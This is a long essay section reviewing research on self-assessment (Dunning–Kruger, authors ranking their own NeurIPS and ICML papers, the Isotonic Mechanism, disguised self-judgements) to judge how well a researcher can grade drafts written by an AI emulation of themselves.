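In the alien task, the whole effect came from the wording used to attribute the theory. A blinded rater is in much the same position as the people who read that the theory was no one's in particular, so blinding should remove this bias completely, as long as the rater can't guess the source.

Blinding would do less at the car-parts supplier. Gaskell reports that the researchers recommended keeping proposers anonymous while others evaluate their ideas, which keeps a manager's name from influencing a committee. Anonymity can't help proposers who evaluate their own ideas, and it wouldn't help the people who folded cranes either. The researchers therefore also recommended having different people produce and evaluate ideas. For an emulation, that would mean using a grader other than the original.

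An original grading an unlabelled draft falls somewhere between these cases, because they have never seen the text but may well suspect where it came from. In the toy model, a rater who is 50% sure that the work is theirs shows half the label effect. The alien experiments cast some doubt on that, because participants knew the theory wasn't theirs, yet imagining that it was still changed their ratings. If imagining is enough, a passing suspicion might produce most of the effect, and blinding would then work only if the rater never wondered who wrote the draft.

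In a blind trial, asking "is this yours?" before each grade puts the idea into the rater's head. It is better to collect all the grades before asking the original how likely it is that each text came from their emulation. The set should also include many texts by other people on the same subjects, so that suspecting every text doesn't help the original identify the emulation's.

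## Poor knowledge of one's own competence

A grader may also know too little to see what is wrong with the work. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, the best-known research on this problem, Kruger and Dunning (1999) argued that in many fields, doing something well takes the same skills as telling whether someone has done it well, so people who lack those skills do badly and fail to notice. The weakest performers therefore overestimate themselves the most, a pattern psychologists now call the Dunning–Kruger effect.

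### Jokes, logic and grammar

Kruger and Dunning tested students at Cornell University on tasks that could be scored against an outside standard. In the first study, 65 students rated how funny 30 jokes were, and their score depended on how closely their ratings matched those of professional comedians. On average, students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile, better than about 12% of the group, but estimated that they were at the 58th.

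Humour is partly a matter of taste, so the other three studies used questions with right answers. Students took a test, then estimated their percentile among their classmates.

| Test | Students | Bottom quarter: actual and estimated percentile | Top quarter: actual and estimated percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 law-school logic questions | 45 | 12 and 62 | 86 and 68 |
| 20 grammar questions | 84 | 10 and 61 | 89 and 70 |
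| 10 card problems | 140 | 13 and 53 | 90 and 79 |

A percentile estimate can be wrong because people misjudge themselves or because they misjudge everyone else, so Kruger and Dunning also asked students how many questions they thought they had got right. In the grammar test, the bottom quarter thought they had answered 12.9 correctly but had answered 9.2, so they had misjudged themselves. The top quarter were nearly right, estimating 16.9 when they had scored 16.4. Their low percentile estimate came mostly from assuming that their classmates had done well too.

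### Grading other people's answers

Four to six weeks after the grammar test, Kruger and Dunning invited back the 17 students from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top. Each student received five tests completed by classmates and estimated how many of the 20 answers in each were right. Kruger and Dunning had chosen these tests so that their scores had the same average and spread as the whole group's. The students then looked at their own tests again and re-rated themselves.

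The top students were better graders. Their marks were wrong by about 1.8 points per test, compared with about 3.5 for the bottom students. Their marks also had an average correlation of 0.66 with the true scores, compared with 0.37 for the bottom students, who could therefore tell better tests from worse ones to some extent, but less well than the top students.

Seeing other people's answers did not help the lowest-scoring students judge their own. Their inflated self-ratings stayed about the same or rose slightly. The highest-scoring students raised their percentile estimates, which had been too low, but did not change their estimates of their own scores. This was sensible, because seeing a classmate's mistakes doesn't help you work out how many questions you got right.

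The students apparently had no answer key, so many of them presumably compared each answer with the one they would have given. A student who does this rewards classmates who made the same mistakes and penalises correct answers that differ from the student's own. This produces a resemblance effect through ignorance, without any vanity. The label effect can't explain it, because the graders knew the tests were other people's. An original grading an emulation without an answer key is in the same position, except that the emulation's mistakes are more likely than a classmate's to match the original's.

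The experiment was small, however, and the difference between the two correlations only just reached significance. Each grader's correlation was also very noisy because it was based on five tests. The finding that the bottom students did not revise their self-ratings is weaker still, since a modest change could easily go undetected in a group of 17.

### What ten minutes of teaching changed

The study with card problems gives stronger evidence that poor performers overrate themselves because they lack knowledge. Each problem showed four cards and a rule, such as "if the card has a vowel on one side, it must have an odd number on the other". The students had to pick which cards to turn over to test the rule. On average, the bottom quarter solved 0.3 out of ten problems and thought they had solved 5.5.

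Kruger and Dunning then gave a randomly chosen half of the students a short training packet on how to test such rules, while the others spent about ten minutes on an unrelated task. Afterwards, all the students marked each answer on their own test as right or wrong. In the bottom quarter, the trained students marked 9.3 of their ten answers accurately and the untrained students only 3.5. The trained students also lowered their estimate of their original score from 5.3 to 1.0, while the untrained students raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3.

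These students marked 3.5 out of ten accurately, which is worse than tossing a coin. They were sure of their answers, and they seem to have used a wrong method that felt right, then checked their work with the same method. *Dunning-Kruger Effect*, a 2021 study of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose puzzles have tempting wrong answers, similarly found that intuitive errors predict overconfidence. A researcher's blind spots, too, are probably more often habits of reasoning that have always seemed fine than gaps in knowledge.

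The training worked much like an answer key, so it unsurprisingly improved the marking. The improvement suggests that people can quickly see their errors once somebody supplies the method they lacked. An original who finds nothing wrong with a draft might change their mind after a statistician spends ten minutes explaining the relevant method.

### How much of the pattern is statistical

Critics have objected since at least 2002 that the famous graph, which plots estimated against actual performance for each quarter of the group, would look much the same if everyone judged themselves equally badly. One reason is regression to the mean. When two measurements are only loosely related, people who are extreme on one tend to be less extreme on the other, so people with very low scores give less extreme estimates on average. The other reason is that most people think they are a little better than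 average.

A small example shows how far these two tendencies go. Suppose that everybody starts from the belief that they are at the 65th percentile and adjusts only slightly for how they actually did:

estimate = 0.8 × 65 + 0.2 × actual percentile

| Quarter | Actual percentile | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 12.5 | 54.5 | +42 |
| Second | 37.5 | 59.5 | +22 |
| Third | 62.5 | 64.5 | +2 |
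| Top | 87.5 | 69.5 | −18 |

All four groups use the same formula, so the bottom group has no less insight than the others. Yet the table closely resembles Kruger and Dunning's results, where the bottom quarter's error on the logic test was +50 and the top quarter's was −18.

Kruger and Dunning anticipated part of this objection, replying that regression alone would make the top and bottom groups err by similar amounts, whereas their bottom group's errors were nearly four times as large. Their reply addresses regression alone, but not regression combined with an above-average starting belief. If the starting belief in the example is 72.5 instead of 65, the errors become +48 and −12, a ratio of four. The average estimate would then be the 68th percentile, well within the range that their students gave.

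*A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022) explains the effect by the limits of the scale. Someone who scores close to zero can hardly underestimate their score, so nearly all of their errors must be overestimates. According to an article from McGill University, Patrick McKnight, a psychologist who had been teaching the effect to his students, repeated an earlier researcher's simulations and decided that the effect came from the way psychologists measured it.

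According to the blog Replication Index, weak performers have more mistakes to overlook. Suppose that everyone fails to notice half of their own mistakes and never doubts a right answer. A person with 12 mistakes will overestimate their score by six points, while a person with four will overestimate it by two. Both are equally good at spotting an error, but the first will miss three times as many when grading their own work.

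None of this, including regression to the mean, explains why training after the test should make people lower their estimate of a score they have already earned.

### Attempts to separate the explanations

Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, proposed two tests that regression to the mean should not distort. If weak performers have less insight, their self-estimates should be more scattered around the overall trend than those of strong performers, and the line relating ability to self-estimate should bend. They gave 929 members of the public a reasoning test, asked them to estimate their own intelligence, and found neither pattern. They concluded that the effect may exist for some skills but be much smaller than earlier reports suggested.

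Gignac and Zajenkowski may have hidden the effect, though, by the way they converted people's answers into IQ scores. People rated themselves on a scale of 25 boxes, which were converted to IQs from 40 to 160 in equal steps. Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, points out that someone who ticked box 20 was therefore given a self-assessed IQ of 135, the 99th percentile. Hiller thinks that such a person more likely meant the 80th percentile or so, an IQ of about 112. If so, the conversion would exaggerate the errors of people at the top and shrink those of people at the bottom. But Hiller is also guessing what people meant, and recommends a reanalysis without providing one.

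In 2021, Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths, in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, repeated the grammar and logic studies online with 3,515 and 3,543 people. They wanted to know whether low scorers are worse at telling which of their answers are right, or whether everyone is equally bad at it and falls back on a prior belief about their ability. Their model describes a person's belief about a single answer as follows:

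chance of believing an answer is right = (1 − ε) × chance it is right + ε × chance it is wrong

In the model, ε is the probability that a person misjudges whether their own answer is right. At 0 they always know, and at 0.5 their judgement is no better than chance. One version of the model used the same ε for everyone, while in the other ε fell as the score rose. The second version fitted the data significantly better in both studies, which supports Kruger and Dunning's claim that low scorers are worse at judging their own performance.

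The difference appears to be small. Letting ε vary reduced the model's squared error by only about 1% for grammar and 1.6% for logic. With the best-fitting values for logic, a person who got five questions out of 20 right would misjudge about 46% of their answers, and one who got 15 right would misjudge about 39%. These percentages shouldn't be taken literally, because Jansen and colleagues inferred them from people's estimates of their total score and fixed some other parts of the model in advance. But they suggest that strong performers are only modestly better at judging their own answers, and that even they are not very good at it.

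*Skill and self-knowledge* (McIntosh, Moore and colleagues, 2022) resolves part of the dispute with an experiment on visual reasoning puzzles. Poor performers had less information to use when judging their answers, but they used what they had as efficiently as anyone else. The paper presents this as refuting the idea that unskilled people have a second, separate handicap in judging themselves. The distinction makes little practical difference for a grader, because someone who lacks the information needed to recognise an error will miss it, however well they use the information they have.

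So there is only weak support for the strong version of the effect, in which incompetent people are uniquely deluded. There is better support for the weaker claim that people who know less about a subject are worse at telling right answers from wrong ones in it. The grading study, the training study, the large replication and even the work of a leading critic all support that claim. It may not hold for every kind of work, however. *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity*, published in 2024, found no strong evidence of the effect in creative work, and research involves some creativity as well as knowledge.

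Most researchers with emulations will be strong in their own field, even if they tend to be overconfident about their papers. But Kruger and Dunning used "incompetent" only to mean less competent than one's peers in a particular domain, and an excellent theorist can be in the bottom quarter for statistics. They also noted that people who know nothing about a subject do not overestimate their ability in it. For example, hardly anyone believes they can translate Slovenian proverbs. The riskiest parts of an emulation's draft are therefore likely to be those on subjects the original researcher only partly understands.

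### Judging one's own performance when working with AI

How well people judge work that a machine has helped to produce also matters for an emulation. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people answer the same 20 logic questions with the help of GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. On average, they got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5 right. The unaided people in the study by Jansen and colleagues averaged 9.5. Most people using GPT-4o rarely prompted it more than once per question, according to *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, an account by Aalto University, which led the research.

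A second experiment, with 452 people, suggests that AI does not make people overconfident. The experiment had its own group working without AI, and everyone could earn a bonus for estimating their score accurately.

| Group | Actual score | Estimated score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AI | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

People who used AI did better work, but they overestimated it by practically the same amount as people who worked without it. They were also about as good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Given one of each, the average person would have been more confident in the right answer about 62% of the time with AI and 61% without it, where 50% is chance.

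Fernandes and colleagues also report, based on a statistical model, that the Dunning–Kruger effect vanished among AI users. In a direct comparison, however, the bottom quarter still overestimated themselves by more than the top quarter did. AI also narrowed the range of scores, which makes any difference between strong and weak performers harder to detect.

People's trust in the model may explain much of why they overestimated their scores. In the first experiment, they guessed that the AI would have answered 17.7 questions correctly on its own, but the true figure was 13.7. About 59% said they relied heavily on it, often by copying in a question and accepting its answer. People who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more. A model from late 2026 would probably answer nearly all of these questions correctly, so trusting it this much would do little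 harm. But an emulation has to produce new research arguments, and it is much harder to establish how reliable a model is at that.

More recent work suggests that people lose track of how much AI is contributing. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) describes research in which students who had practised with unrestricted access to a language model did not realise that they did worse in a later exam without it. In experiments reported in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people used AI on simple tasks more often than people had predicted, with no sign that it saved them time or effort. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) reports small to moderate declines in how accurately people judge themselves when they routinely hand work to AI and seldom evaluate themselves, though it draws on many different kinds of study.

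*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) offers a simple explanation: AI separates the quality of a person's output from their competence. A novice's essay usually reads like a novice's, which gives its author some idea of their ability, but with AI it may read like an expert's. A researcher who has worked with an emulation for a year could similarly mistake its fluent paragraphs on an unfamiliar subject for evidence that they now understand the subject well enough to grade the writing.

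### Why blinding cannot supply missing knowledge

Suppose a draft uses a statistical test that is invalid for its data, and the original has never learned why. They will miss the error whether the draft carries their own name, a rival's name or no name. In the toy model of the first section, removing the label doesn't change the term for gaps in knowledge.

Blinding can still help people catch errors in their own work that they are able to see but don't look for. In experiments by Trouche and colleagues, the people who rejected their own bad arguments when they thought someone else had written them evidently had the knowledge to do so but had not applied it to their own work. Relabeling work as someone else's may therefore reduce oversights caused by carelessness, but it can't reduce those caused by ignorance.

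Checking a piece of work sometimes takes less knowledge than producing it. Kruger and Dunning gave the example of basketball coaches, who understand the game very well but may be unable to dunk. A mathematician can likewise verify a proof they could not have found, and a programmer can run a test on code they don't fully understand. But *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise*, a 2023 review of how well doctors assess themselves, points out that the two kinds of knowledge largely overlap in many subjects. They probably overlap most in the fuzzy tasks that Bowkis and colleagues describe, which have no proof to check or test to run.

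### A worked example of a shared blind spot

The numbers in this example are invented. An emulation writes a draft with ten errors. Six are of a kind the original also tends to make, and the original misses 90% of these. The other four are of kinds the original understands well, and the original misses only 20% of them. An outside reviewer, who knows the work less well, misses 30% of every kind.

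| Kind of error | Errors in the draft | Found by the original | Found by the outside reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared with the original | 6 | 0.6 | 4.2 |
| Not shared | 4 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Total | 10 | 3.8 | 7.0 |

The original is the better reader on familiar ground but finds only slightly more than half as many errors overall. They would also see no reason to worry, because if they believed that they miss 20% of all errors, they would conclude from finding 3.8 that the draft had contained about 4.8 and that only one was left. In fact 6.2 would be left, including 5.4 of the shared kind.

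Shared blind spots can also lead a grader to rank drafts in the wrong order. Suppose a second draft has only seven errors, none of them shared. The original would find 5.6 errors in it and 3.8 in the first draft, so it would prefer the first draft, which has ten. The outside reviewer would find 4.9 and 7.0, and would rank the two correctly. Subtracting a constant from the original's marks can't correct the ranking, because the size of its mistake differs between drafts.

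Even if blinding led the original author to catch all four of the errors they understand, they would find only 4.6 of the ten. Adding a second reader would help much more than blinding. If readers miss errors independently of each other, the original author and an outside reviewer would together find about 8.1, and two outside reviewers would find 9.1. The 9.1 is probably too high, because reviewers from the same field are likely to have learned the same bad habits.

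All of this assumes that the emulation copies the original's gaps, and there is some reason to doubt that. The underlying language model was trained on far more text than any researcher has read, so it may have learned the statistics that the original never did. Its errors might then be of a different kind, such as an invented reference, which the original could spot at once. Current simulations may also be too crude to copy anyone's gaps closely. Peng and colleagues found that the simulations they tested tracked their originals' answers only weakly, although those were answers to survey questions, not research arguments.

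With the miss rates above, the original would find more errors than the outside reviewer only if it shared fewer than about 1.4 of the ten errors with the emulation. A crude emulation might meet that condition, but a more faithful one would reproduce more of the original's reasoning, including the faulty parts, so the original could become a less useful grader as the emulation improved.

There seems to be no direct measurement yet of how often emulations make the same kinds of mistakes as their originals. To measure this, outside experts could list the errors in a researcher's own papers and in the emulation's drafts, and see how far the two lists overlap. They could then plant errors of both kinds in new drafts and count how many the original finds. If the original missed both kinds equally often, that pair would have no shared blind spot worth worrying about.

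## Researchers rating their own conference papers

Most participants in the experiments described so far were students, online volunteers or employees, and few were judging research. Two large surveys of machine-learning researchers come closer to an original grading an emulation, because the participants judged papers they had just submitted to a conference. Conferences in this field review full papers, and acceptance usually counts as final publication, so the researchers had a real stake in the outcome.

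### Forecasts of acceptance

The first survey took place in 2021 at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (*How do authors’ perceptions of their papers compare with co-authors’ perceptions*, 2024) asked authors to estimate the chance that NeurIPS would accept each of their papers, and reminded them that it had accepted about 21% of submissions over the previous four years. The median of their 9,907 forecasts was 70%, but NeurIPS accepted 25.8% of submissions.

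Low forecasts were fairly accurate. Papers given a chance of up to 35% got in about as often as their authors expected. Above 35%, the forecasts had no correlation with acceptance, so a paper forecast at 90% was no more likely to get in than one at 50%. An original's low marks may similarly deserve more trust than their high ones, but low marks may also be rare, since fewer than 15% of the forecasts were below 40%.

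Some of the overestimate may come from underrating luck rather than overrating the paper. In the 2022 preprint of their survey, Rastogi and colleagues report that NeurIPS sent 10% of that year's submissions to two independent committees, which reached different decisions on 23% of them. About half of the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other. Even an author who knew that one committee had accepted their paper should therefore have given it only about a 50% chance with a second, but the typical author gave 70% without that knowledge.

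A forecast of acceptance isn't a grade, either. For grades, Rastogi and colleagues cite a much smaller survey by Gardner and colleagues, who collected 60 responses from authors at an engineering-education conference. About 75% rated their own paper above the average of its reviewers' ratings. Without bias, one would expect roughly half to do so.

The NeurIPS forecasts covered only 26.7% of the possible author-paper pairs. However, 27% of the forecasts were for papers that NeurIPS later accepted, so the respondents' papers were probably about as strong as everyone else's. Authors may also have exaggerated in case a reviewer or co-author saw their answers, although the organisers had promised to keep the answers private.

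After the first reviews arrived, Rastogi and colleagues asked authors whether their opinions of their own papers had changed. In over 30% of the responses about papers that NeurIPS later rejected, authors said the reviews had improved their opinion of the paper. This is weak evidence against relying on outside criticism to lower the inflated marks people give their own work. The response rate was only 12.3%, though, and some reviews of rejected papers presumably contained deserved praise.

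### Scoring the forecasts

Rastogi and colleagues measured the errors with the Brier score, a standard measure of how accurate probability forecasts are:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the conference accepts the paper and 0 if it rejects it, so lower scores are better. Suppose that an author gives every paper a 70% chance and the conference accepts one in four. Each accepted paper contributes (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and each rejected paper contributes (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. The author's score is therefore:

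0.25 × 0.09 + 0.75 × 0.49 = 0.39

An author who gave every paper 25% would score about 0.19. One who gave every paper 50% would score 0.25, whatever the conference decided.

Authors at NeurIPS, even those who knew the review process from the inside, would have made better forecasts by answering 50% every time. Researchers invited to supervise other reviewers scored 0.33 and those invited to review scored 0.36, a difference that was not statistically significant. Men scored 0.40 and women 0.44. Lower scores are better.

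The Brier score combines two kinds of error. Someone's forecasts can be too high throughout (level error), or they can fail to separate the papers that will be accepted from those that won't (poor ordering). Rankings measure only the ordering.

### Rankings of one's own papers

Rastogi and colleagues also asked authors with more than one submission to rank their papers by scientific contribution. When NeurIPS accepted one paper of a pair and rejected the other, the author had ranked the rejected one higher 34% of the time. Random rankings would have done so 50% of the time, so the authors' rankings matched the decisions better than chance, though less closely than one might expect.

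But the decisions were noisy too, and the experiment with two committees gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If the first committee accepted one of two randomly chosen papers and rejected the other, the second committee would make the same choice about 46% of the time, make the opposite choice about 7% of the time, and otherwise accept or reject both. If a coin toss settled those ties, the two committees would agree about 69% of the time. The authors agreed with the decisions 66% of the time, and their task was probably harder, since two papers by the same person tend to be closer in quality than two random ones.

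Co-authors who ranked the same two joint papers disagreed 32% of the time. If every pair has a true order and co-authors make mistakes independently, each must be right about 80% of the time, because 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. Co-authors probably share some mistakes, which would make their accuracy lower. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that perhaps nobody can rank papers objectively. Still, the co-authors agreed more often (68% of the time) than the independent conference reviewers Bao and colleagues studied, who agreed on the better of two papers 61% of the time.

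Two years later, Su, Zhang and colleagues asked researchers to rank their own submissions to ICML, another of the field's largest conferences, and told them that the answers would not affect decisions. *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (2024) reports rankings from 1,342 authors, covering 2,592 submissions. On a ten-point scale, reviewers gave the authors' top-ranked papers an average of 4.80 and their bottom-ranked papers 4.50. ICML accepted about 38% of the top-ranked papers and 26% of the bottom-ranked ones.

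For 42.2% of authors, the paper they had ranked lowest scored at least as well as the one they had ranked highest. With random rankings, the figure would have been a little over 50%, because it includes ties. On average, authors had put the chance of this happening to them at 36.6%. They were therefore overconfident about the order of their papers as well, but only by about six percentage points, whereas the authors at NeurIPS overestimated their chance of acceptance by more than 40 points.

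### Which papers other researchers cited

Review scores are a poor measure of quality, so Su, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, counted how often other papers cited the ICML submissions over 16 months. They had usable data for 797 authors and 1,527 papers. The papers that authors ranked highest among their own received 20 citations on average, twice as many as those they ranked lowest.

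| Papers | Top-ranked | Bottom-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, average citations | 27.4 | 13.8 |
| Accepted, median citations | 8 | 6 |
| Rejected, average citations | 12.4 | 6.4 |
| Rejected, median citations | 3 | 2 |

The medians are much closer together than the averages. The typical top-ranked paper received only slightly more citations than the typical bottom-ranked one, and a few highly cited papers account for most of the gap between the averages. One top-ranked paper had 979 citations.

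Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 had at least one author who ranked them first. This is weaker evidence of authors' judgment than it seems, because an author with two submissions has to rank one of them first, and a paper with several authors has several chances to be ranked first. Five of the 22 had an author who ranked them last. Reviewers did nearly as well as authors, giving 14 of the 22 the highest initial score among at least one author's submissions.

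Su and colleagues nevertheless conclude that authors' rankings predict citations better than review scores do. Among accepted papers, each author's best-scoring paper received 25.6 citations on average and their worst-scoring one 17.6, but the difference was not statistically significant. This comparison puts the scores at a disadvantage because they largely determine which papers are accepted, so looking only at accepted papers discards much of their predictive power. The authors' rankings played no part in acceptance, so they lose less of theirs.

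Authors may also have caused the citations they seemed to predict, by promoting their favourites. When Su and colleagues checked for this, the result held without self-citations, and the top-ranked papers had appeared online only four days earlier on average. The top-ranked papers also drew more than twice as many citations in the first two months after the conference opened, too soon for publicity there to have led to many new papers citing them. That last check is weak, because authors had posted over half of the submissions online before seeing their reviews and could have been promoting their favourites for months.

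Participation was voluntary, and only about 30% of authors with several submissions sent a ranking. Those who found their papers hard to rank may have ignored the request. The ranked papers had slightly better scores than submissions in general (4.66 against 4.53). The citation study then lost about 40% of the ranked papers when matching them to citation records.

Citations also measure how much other people use a paper, which depends only partly on its quality. Comparing papers by the same author roughly controls for field, but one may still have had a more fashionable subject. An author who ranked papers by likely popularity would do well on this measure even if the more popular paper was less sound. The citation results are therefore decent evidence that researchers can tell which of their papers will attract attention, but weaker evidence that they can tell which are right.

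### The Isotonic Mechanism

Weijie Su, who worked on both ICML studies, had proposed a way to combine authors' rankings with reviewers' scores in 2021. The Isotonic Mechanism changes the scores by the smallest amount that makes them fit the author's order. If *y* stands for the reviewers' scores and *r* for the adjusted ones, the rule is:

minimise (y₁ − r₁)² + … + (yₙ − rₙ)², where *r* may never rise from one paper to the next down the author's ranking

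In ICML's example, four papers have review scores of 8, 7, 4 and 3. The author ranks them 1, 3, 2, 4, disagreeing with the reviewers about the order of papers 2 and 3.

1. Write the scores in the author's order: 8, 4, 7, 3.
2. Look for a score that is lower than the one after it. Here the 4 comes before the 7.
3. Replace those two scores with their average, which gives 8, 5.5, 5.5, 3.
4. Check again. No score is now lower than the next, so the procedure ends. In the original numbering, the papers have scores of 8, 5.5, 5.5 and 3.

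Averaging is the repair with the smallest total squared change. It moves two scores by 1.5 points each, for a total of 4.5, while swapping the 4 and the 7 would give a total of 18. Sometimes one repair creates a new conflict. If paper 1 had scored 5 instead of 8, step 3 would give 5, 5.5, 5.5 and 3, and the first three papers would then all get their average, 5.33.

The adjusted scores add up to 22, as the original scores did. The total stays the same for any ranking, so authors can't raise the average score of their own papers. It makes sense to have authors rank their papers while reviewers determine the average score if authors are fairly good at ranking their papers but bad at judging how high the scores should be.

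Su proved that authors do best by ranking honestly if each extra point on a paper is worth at least as much to them as the point before. Such authors prefer a 9 and a 3 to two 6s. A false ranking tends to leave the author worse off because it causes more averaging, which pulls scores together. Su also proved that a mechanism can get honest answers in this way only if it relies on comparisons between the author's own papers, so asking authors for actual scores would not work.

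To test the mechanism on the ICML 2023 data, Su and colleagues picked one review score at random for each paper, adjusted it, and compared the result with the average of the paper's other scores. The adjustment reduced the squared error by 23.5%. The true reduction is probably larger, since the other scores were noisy too. But some of the gain comes from averaging, which reduces noise even when the author's ranking is uninformative. For two equally good papers whose reviewers err independently, even a random ranking would reduce the true squared error by a quarter on average.

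### ICML 2026 and the replies of other researchers

ICML began using authors' rankings of their own papers in its review process in 2026. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* (Su and Su) explains that the organisers adjust a paper's initial scores to fit each ranking its authors supply, then average the results. They tell the area chair, the senior researcher who oversees the paper's reviews, roughly how far the adjusted score is from the original. The area chair can then re-examine the reviews or recruit another reviewer. ICML describes the rankings as a way to flag papers that may need more attention, so they don't directly decide which papers are accepted.

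The area chair does not learn the direction of the difference, so papers 2 and 3 in the example above would get the same flag, although the author thinks the reviewers overrated one and underrated the other. This draws attention to a possibly bad review without letting the author's opinion influence the area chair. Taking part is optional, and an author who declares all their papers equally good changes nothing.

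In May 2026, Su, Zhang and colleagues wrote in *Rejoinder* that a randomised experiment was under way at the conference and that they expected to report on it later in the year. No results seem to be public yet. The experiment should help show whether authors stay honest when their rankings have consequences, which the earlier data can't show. In the 2023 survey, only 59.4% said they would be likely to give the same ranking if ICML used it to make decisions.

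*Rejoinder* answers six commentaries on the ICML 2023 study in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*, and many of the commentators' doubts are about honesty. Koyejo and Haupt, as well as Bengio and Zhang, pointed out that authors may care mainly about how many of their papers are accepted. Suppose papers need a 6 and an author's two papers have scores of 8 and 5. If the author prefers the first paper and says so, the scores don't change and only that paper is accepted. If the author claims to prefer the second, both scores become 6.5 and both papers are accepted. Su's proof doesn't cover this author, who values the point that takes a paper over the threshold far more than any point after it.

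Several commentators also expected favouritism. A professor might rank a student's paper too high because the student is about to look for a job, and researchers might favour the papers on which they are first author. Su and colleagues accept that such motives are real and fall outside their theory, but argue that authors have less reason to cheat when their rankings are used to flag papers for extra attention than when they are used to adjust the scores that decide acceptance. *Recommending Best Paper Awards for ML/AI Conferences via the Isotonic Mechanism* (2026) extends the approach to prizes and finds that honesty requires weaker assumptions when each author may nominate only one paper.

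Wang and Shi (2025), in *From Authors to Reviewers*, added that conferences take place every year, so authors could learn by trial and error which rankings benefit them. They also objected that the mechanism doesn't help authors with a single submission, who are often newcomers. Su and colleagues answered that 77% of the papers at ICML 2023 had at least one author with several submissions.

As an alternative, Wang and Shi suggested using each reviewer's ranking of the papers they review. This removes the error from reviewers who score too high or too low overall, without involving the authors. In their main simulation, the typical error was 0.85 points with plain average scores, 0.79 with authors' rankings, 0.75 with reviewers' rankings and 0.71 with both. The simulation somewhat overstates the benefit of both methods because it assumes that authors rank their papers perfectly and that reviewers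 adjust their scores to fit a ranking, as Wang and Shi's method requires. When the simulated reviewers had no bias, using their rankings made the error slightly larger.

Bengio and Zhang proposed asking authors about novelty, rigour and long-term impact separately. Separate marks would suit an original grading an emulation too.

### Asking an original to rank drafts

The two surveys suggest that researchers greatly overrate their own papers but rank them moderately well. This fits the toy model in the first section, where the label and resemblance effects cancel out of the ranking if every item is one's own and about equally typical of one's work. It therefore seems safer to ask an original to rank ten of their emulation's drafts than to mark each one out of ten. Outside graders could supply the scores, and the Isotonic Mechanism is one way to combine those with the original's ranking.

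That order may be less informative than the rankings at ICML, because researchers know things about their own papers that no reader can see, such as which experiments failed and how fragile the main result was. An original doesn't know these things about a draft they didn't write. The biases also no longer cancel out if some drafts resemble the original's work more closely than others, or if the original has edited some more than others. Shared blind spots could still distort the order.

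Both surveys asked researchers to rank only their own papers, so a general preference for their own work could not affect the order. In a ranking that mixed their papers with other people's, that preference could lift all of their papers above better work. An original who ranks their emulation's drafts against a colleague's papers is making a mixed ranking, and the rankings from NeurIPS and ICML are not evidence that they would do it well. Conferences could test this easily, because many authors also review. They could ask each reviewer to place one of their own submissions among the papers they have just reviewed, then have other reviewers rank the same set. The average difference in that submission's position would measure how many places authors move their own papers up.

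## Judging one's own voice, handwriting and accent without recognising them

Authors who rank their own papers know which papers are theirs. To find out how much favouritism would remain without that knowledge, psychologists have disguised people's voices, handwriting and accents, mixed them with other people's, and asked them to judge each one. An unrecognised self-judgement is a rating that people give their own work or voice without knowing it is theirs. In the toy model of the first section, such an experiment tries to set the rater's belief that the work is theirs to zero, so that any remaining favouritism must come from resemblance. Much of the argument about these experiments is about whether that belief really is zero, which is hard to confirm.

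### Wolff's disguised recordings

Werner Wolff, a psychology student in Berlin, began experimenting with disguised self-judgements in the late 1920s. *Person und Form* (Keller, 2021), a German history of personality testing, describes how he gathered the material. Participants spoke a sentence into a wax dictation machine and retold a fairy tale. A hidden camera photographed their profile while they looked into a stereoscope, and another photographed their hands while they pressed two bell buttons in what they thought was a reaction-time test. Wolff then inked over the profiles, leaving only the outline of the head and face, and covered any sleeves and wristwatches in the hand photographs.

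Wolff asked the participants to describe the character they thought each item expressed, without telling them that some of the items were their own. They were much worse at identifying their own recorded voice than other people's. With every kind of material, they reacted more emotionally to their own items than to other people's, and described their own either more kindly or more harshly.

Later psychologists concentrated on the kinder descriptions, and "the Wolff phenomenon" came to mean that people judge their own disguised products favourably. A grader who is always kinder to their own work makes a level error, while one who feels more strongly about it in both directions may be right on average but will overrate some items and underrate others, which also distorts their ranking. Wolff's data can't settle which pattern is right, because the groups were small and the participants were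 judging character, not quality. In a review of Wolff's 1943 book *The Expression of Personality*, Ross Stagner also objected that Wolff had done too little to check whether the results were reliable and valid.

### Half-recognised work

In 1940 Huntley continued this research with disguised voices, handwriting and other records, and again found that people who did not recognise their own samples judged them more favourably than other people's. *Unrecognized self-judgments, experiments related to the "wolff-phenomenon"* (Wippler-De Bruin, 1972) reports that the most favourable judgements came from people who partly recognised a sample as their own. People who fully recognised their work gave more moderate judgements, which Huntley attributed to a fear of seeming pretentious.

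If the same holds for research, poor blinding could be worse than none. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an original adds 0.5 points to the emulation's drafts when they suspect nothing, 1.5 when they half-suspect the source, and 0.8 when the drafts are labelled. Compared with labelling, good blinding would then lower the mark by 0.3 points and poor blinding would raise it by 0.7. The toy model can't represent this pattern because its label effect grows with the rater's belief. It would need another term for modesty, which applies only when raters know they are judging themselves.

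Huntley's finding may also have arisen because the favourable opinion caused the partial recognition. People generally expect their own work to be good, so someone who likes a sample of handwriting may start to wonder whether it is theirs. An experimenter could test this by randomly distorting some samples lightly and others heavily, then checking whether writers gave their own lightly distorted samples better marks than other people did.

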